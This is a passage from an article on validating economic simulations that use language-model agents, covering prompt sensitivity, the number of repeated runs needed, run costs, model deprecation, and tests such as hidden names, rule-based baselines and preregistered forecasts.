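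Some changes to a simulation ought to affect its result. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 people and varied how closely people with similar views were connected at the start. A modest increase raised the share of interactions between like-minded people from 46 to 54 percent. Real networks differ in the same way, so this limits the claim to networks of a certain kind but doesn't count against the simulation. If rewriting a persona as a table changes the result, however, the finding depends on how the researchers built the simulation.

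Ye and colleagues therefore want researchers to list in advance which changes should matter and which shouldn't. They would require the most checks for claims about policy. To study a rebate, for example, a modeller could write ten equivalent prompts and run the economy with and without the payment under each. If households spend 18 to 26 cents of each rebate dollar across the ten versions, the wording matters little. If the range is 5 to 60 cents, the simulation gives no useful estimate.

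### Repeatability

Most of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed relied on a single run. Users of rule-based models often make do with 50 or 100, according to Blando and colleagues, who instead choose the precision they want and keep running the model until they reach it. The number of runs they need is roughly

n = (1.96 × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the acceptable margin of error at 95 percent confidence. For the Phillips-curve correlation, Itkin's repeated runs had a standard deviation of up to about 0.2. A single run then has a margin of about 0.39 in either direction, so a reported −0.6 could reflect an average anywhere from about −0.2 to −1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 62 runs.

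Larooij and Törnberg blame the cost of calling the language model. In their example, each run makes 100,000 calls, and a modeller tries ten values for each of two settings, repeating every combination ten times. At mid-2025 prices, these 1,000 runs would cost $5,000 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Larooij and Törnberg estimate half a million dollars for the full GPT-4.1, but their own figure of $100 per run gives $100,000.

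Cost is now a poor reason not to repeat a simulation of EconAgent's size. At the prices Saxena and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Luna, a run with 100 households costs about $1.60, so 62 runs cost about $100. Longer prompts would raise the cost, but it would still be small for a research project.

Repeated runs don't help if the language model is no longer available. Companies update and withdraw the models they host, as Horton and colleagues found with GPT-3. The replacement may behave differently, as newer GPT models did in Anesti and colleagues' inflation test. A ministry that simulated its current policy with one version and a reform with the next could mistake a difference between the models for an effect of the reform.

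Researchers can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and keeping a copy. However, without extra training, the open models in HouseholdBench were less accurate than the leading proprietary ones.

### Tests that a wrong simulation would probably fail

Researchers have already run most of the tests that could distinguish a good simulation from one that gets its results right by luck, but mainly on parts of an economy.

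| Test | What it can rule out | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict individual choices made after the training cutoff | The model recalled the answers | Huang and colleagues; Anesti and colleagues |
| Compare with simple baselines | The outcome was easy to predict | Huang and colleagues; Saxena and colleagues |
| Put a plain rule in the same environment | The equations produced the result | Li and colleagues; Itkin; Chopra and colleagues |
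| Hide names and dates | The model recognised the event | Liu and colleagues, for dates in a survey |
| Change the language model | The result belongs to one model | Kuroki and colleagues; Regmi and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| Register a forecast in advance | The modeller adjusted the simulation afterwards | Apparently nobody, for a whole economy |

Huang and colleagues tested one household at a time, but a modeller could apply the same idea to a whole economy. The modeller would take households from a survey conducted after the cutoff, run the simulation for a year without any further real data, and compare the simulated households with the next year's survey. This comparison would reveal errors that build up from month to month.

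A simulation's aggregate results need a baseline as much as its agents' individual choices do. If the real unemployment rate usually moves by 0.1 percentage points a month, a simulation that misses next month's rate by 0.3 points has three times the typical error of a forecast of no change.

Replacing the language model with a rule works best when the modeller plans for it from the start. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated market where companies develop AI models, other organisations test and fund them, and customers choose among them. The companies, funders and regulator can run on either a language model or simple rules, while everything else stays the same. The researchers use many rule-based runs to measure effects, and a few language-model runs to check the direction of those effects and read the agents' reasons. If both versions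 give the same result, the language model isn't needed to explain it. If they differ, only data on real behaviour can show which is better. The rule should also be a strong one fitted to such data, unlike the borrowed rules in Li and colleagues' comparison.

Larooij and Törnberg report that Hua and colleagues disguised the countries in a simulation of world wars, then revealed them to see whether the outcome changed. In a similar test of EconAgent, a modeller could replace COVID-19 with an invented disease in an unnamed country and describe the disease's dangers in the prompt. If unemployment rose only when the prompt named COVID-19, recall would be the likely explanation. The prompt would have to keep the facts that people knew at the time, because removing them could also change a sensible decision.

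Han and colleagues found that few simulated economies stay aligned with real data over time. They propose comparing each simulation with new observations and correcting it when it drifts. These corrections would improve short-term forecasts, but they could also hide flaws in the model. If a modeller resets unemployment to the real figure every month, the simulation will stay close to the real data even if its households respond to taxes in the wrong way.

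A registered forecast avoids this problem. Before a rebate goes out, the modeller would publish the language model's version, the prompts, the code and a predicted effect with a margin of error. Economists with rule-based and HANK models would do the same, and everyone would agree on how to measure the outcome. To show which model is more accurate, the predictions have to differ by more than the measurement error. If one model predicts that households will spend 15 cents per dollar and another predicts 20, an estimate of 18 cents with a margin of 6 is consistent with both.

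One success could also be luck. If three models are equally good, each has a 1 in 3 chance of coming closest once, but a particular model has only a 1 in 243 chance of coming closest five times in a row.
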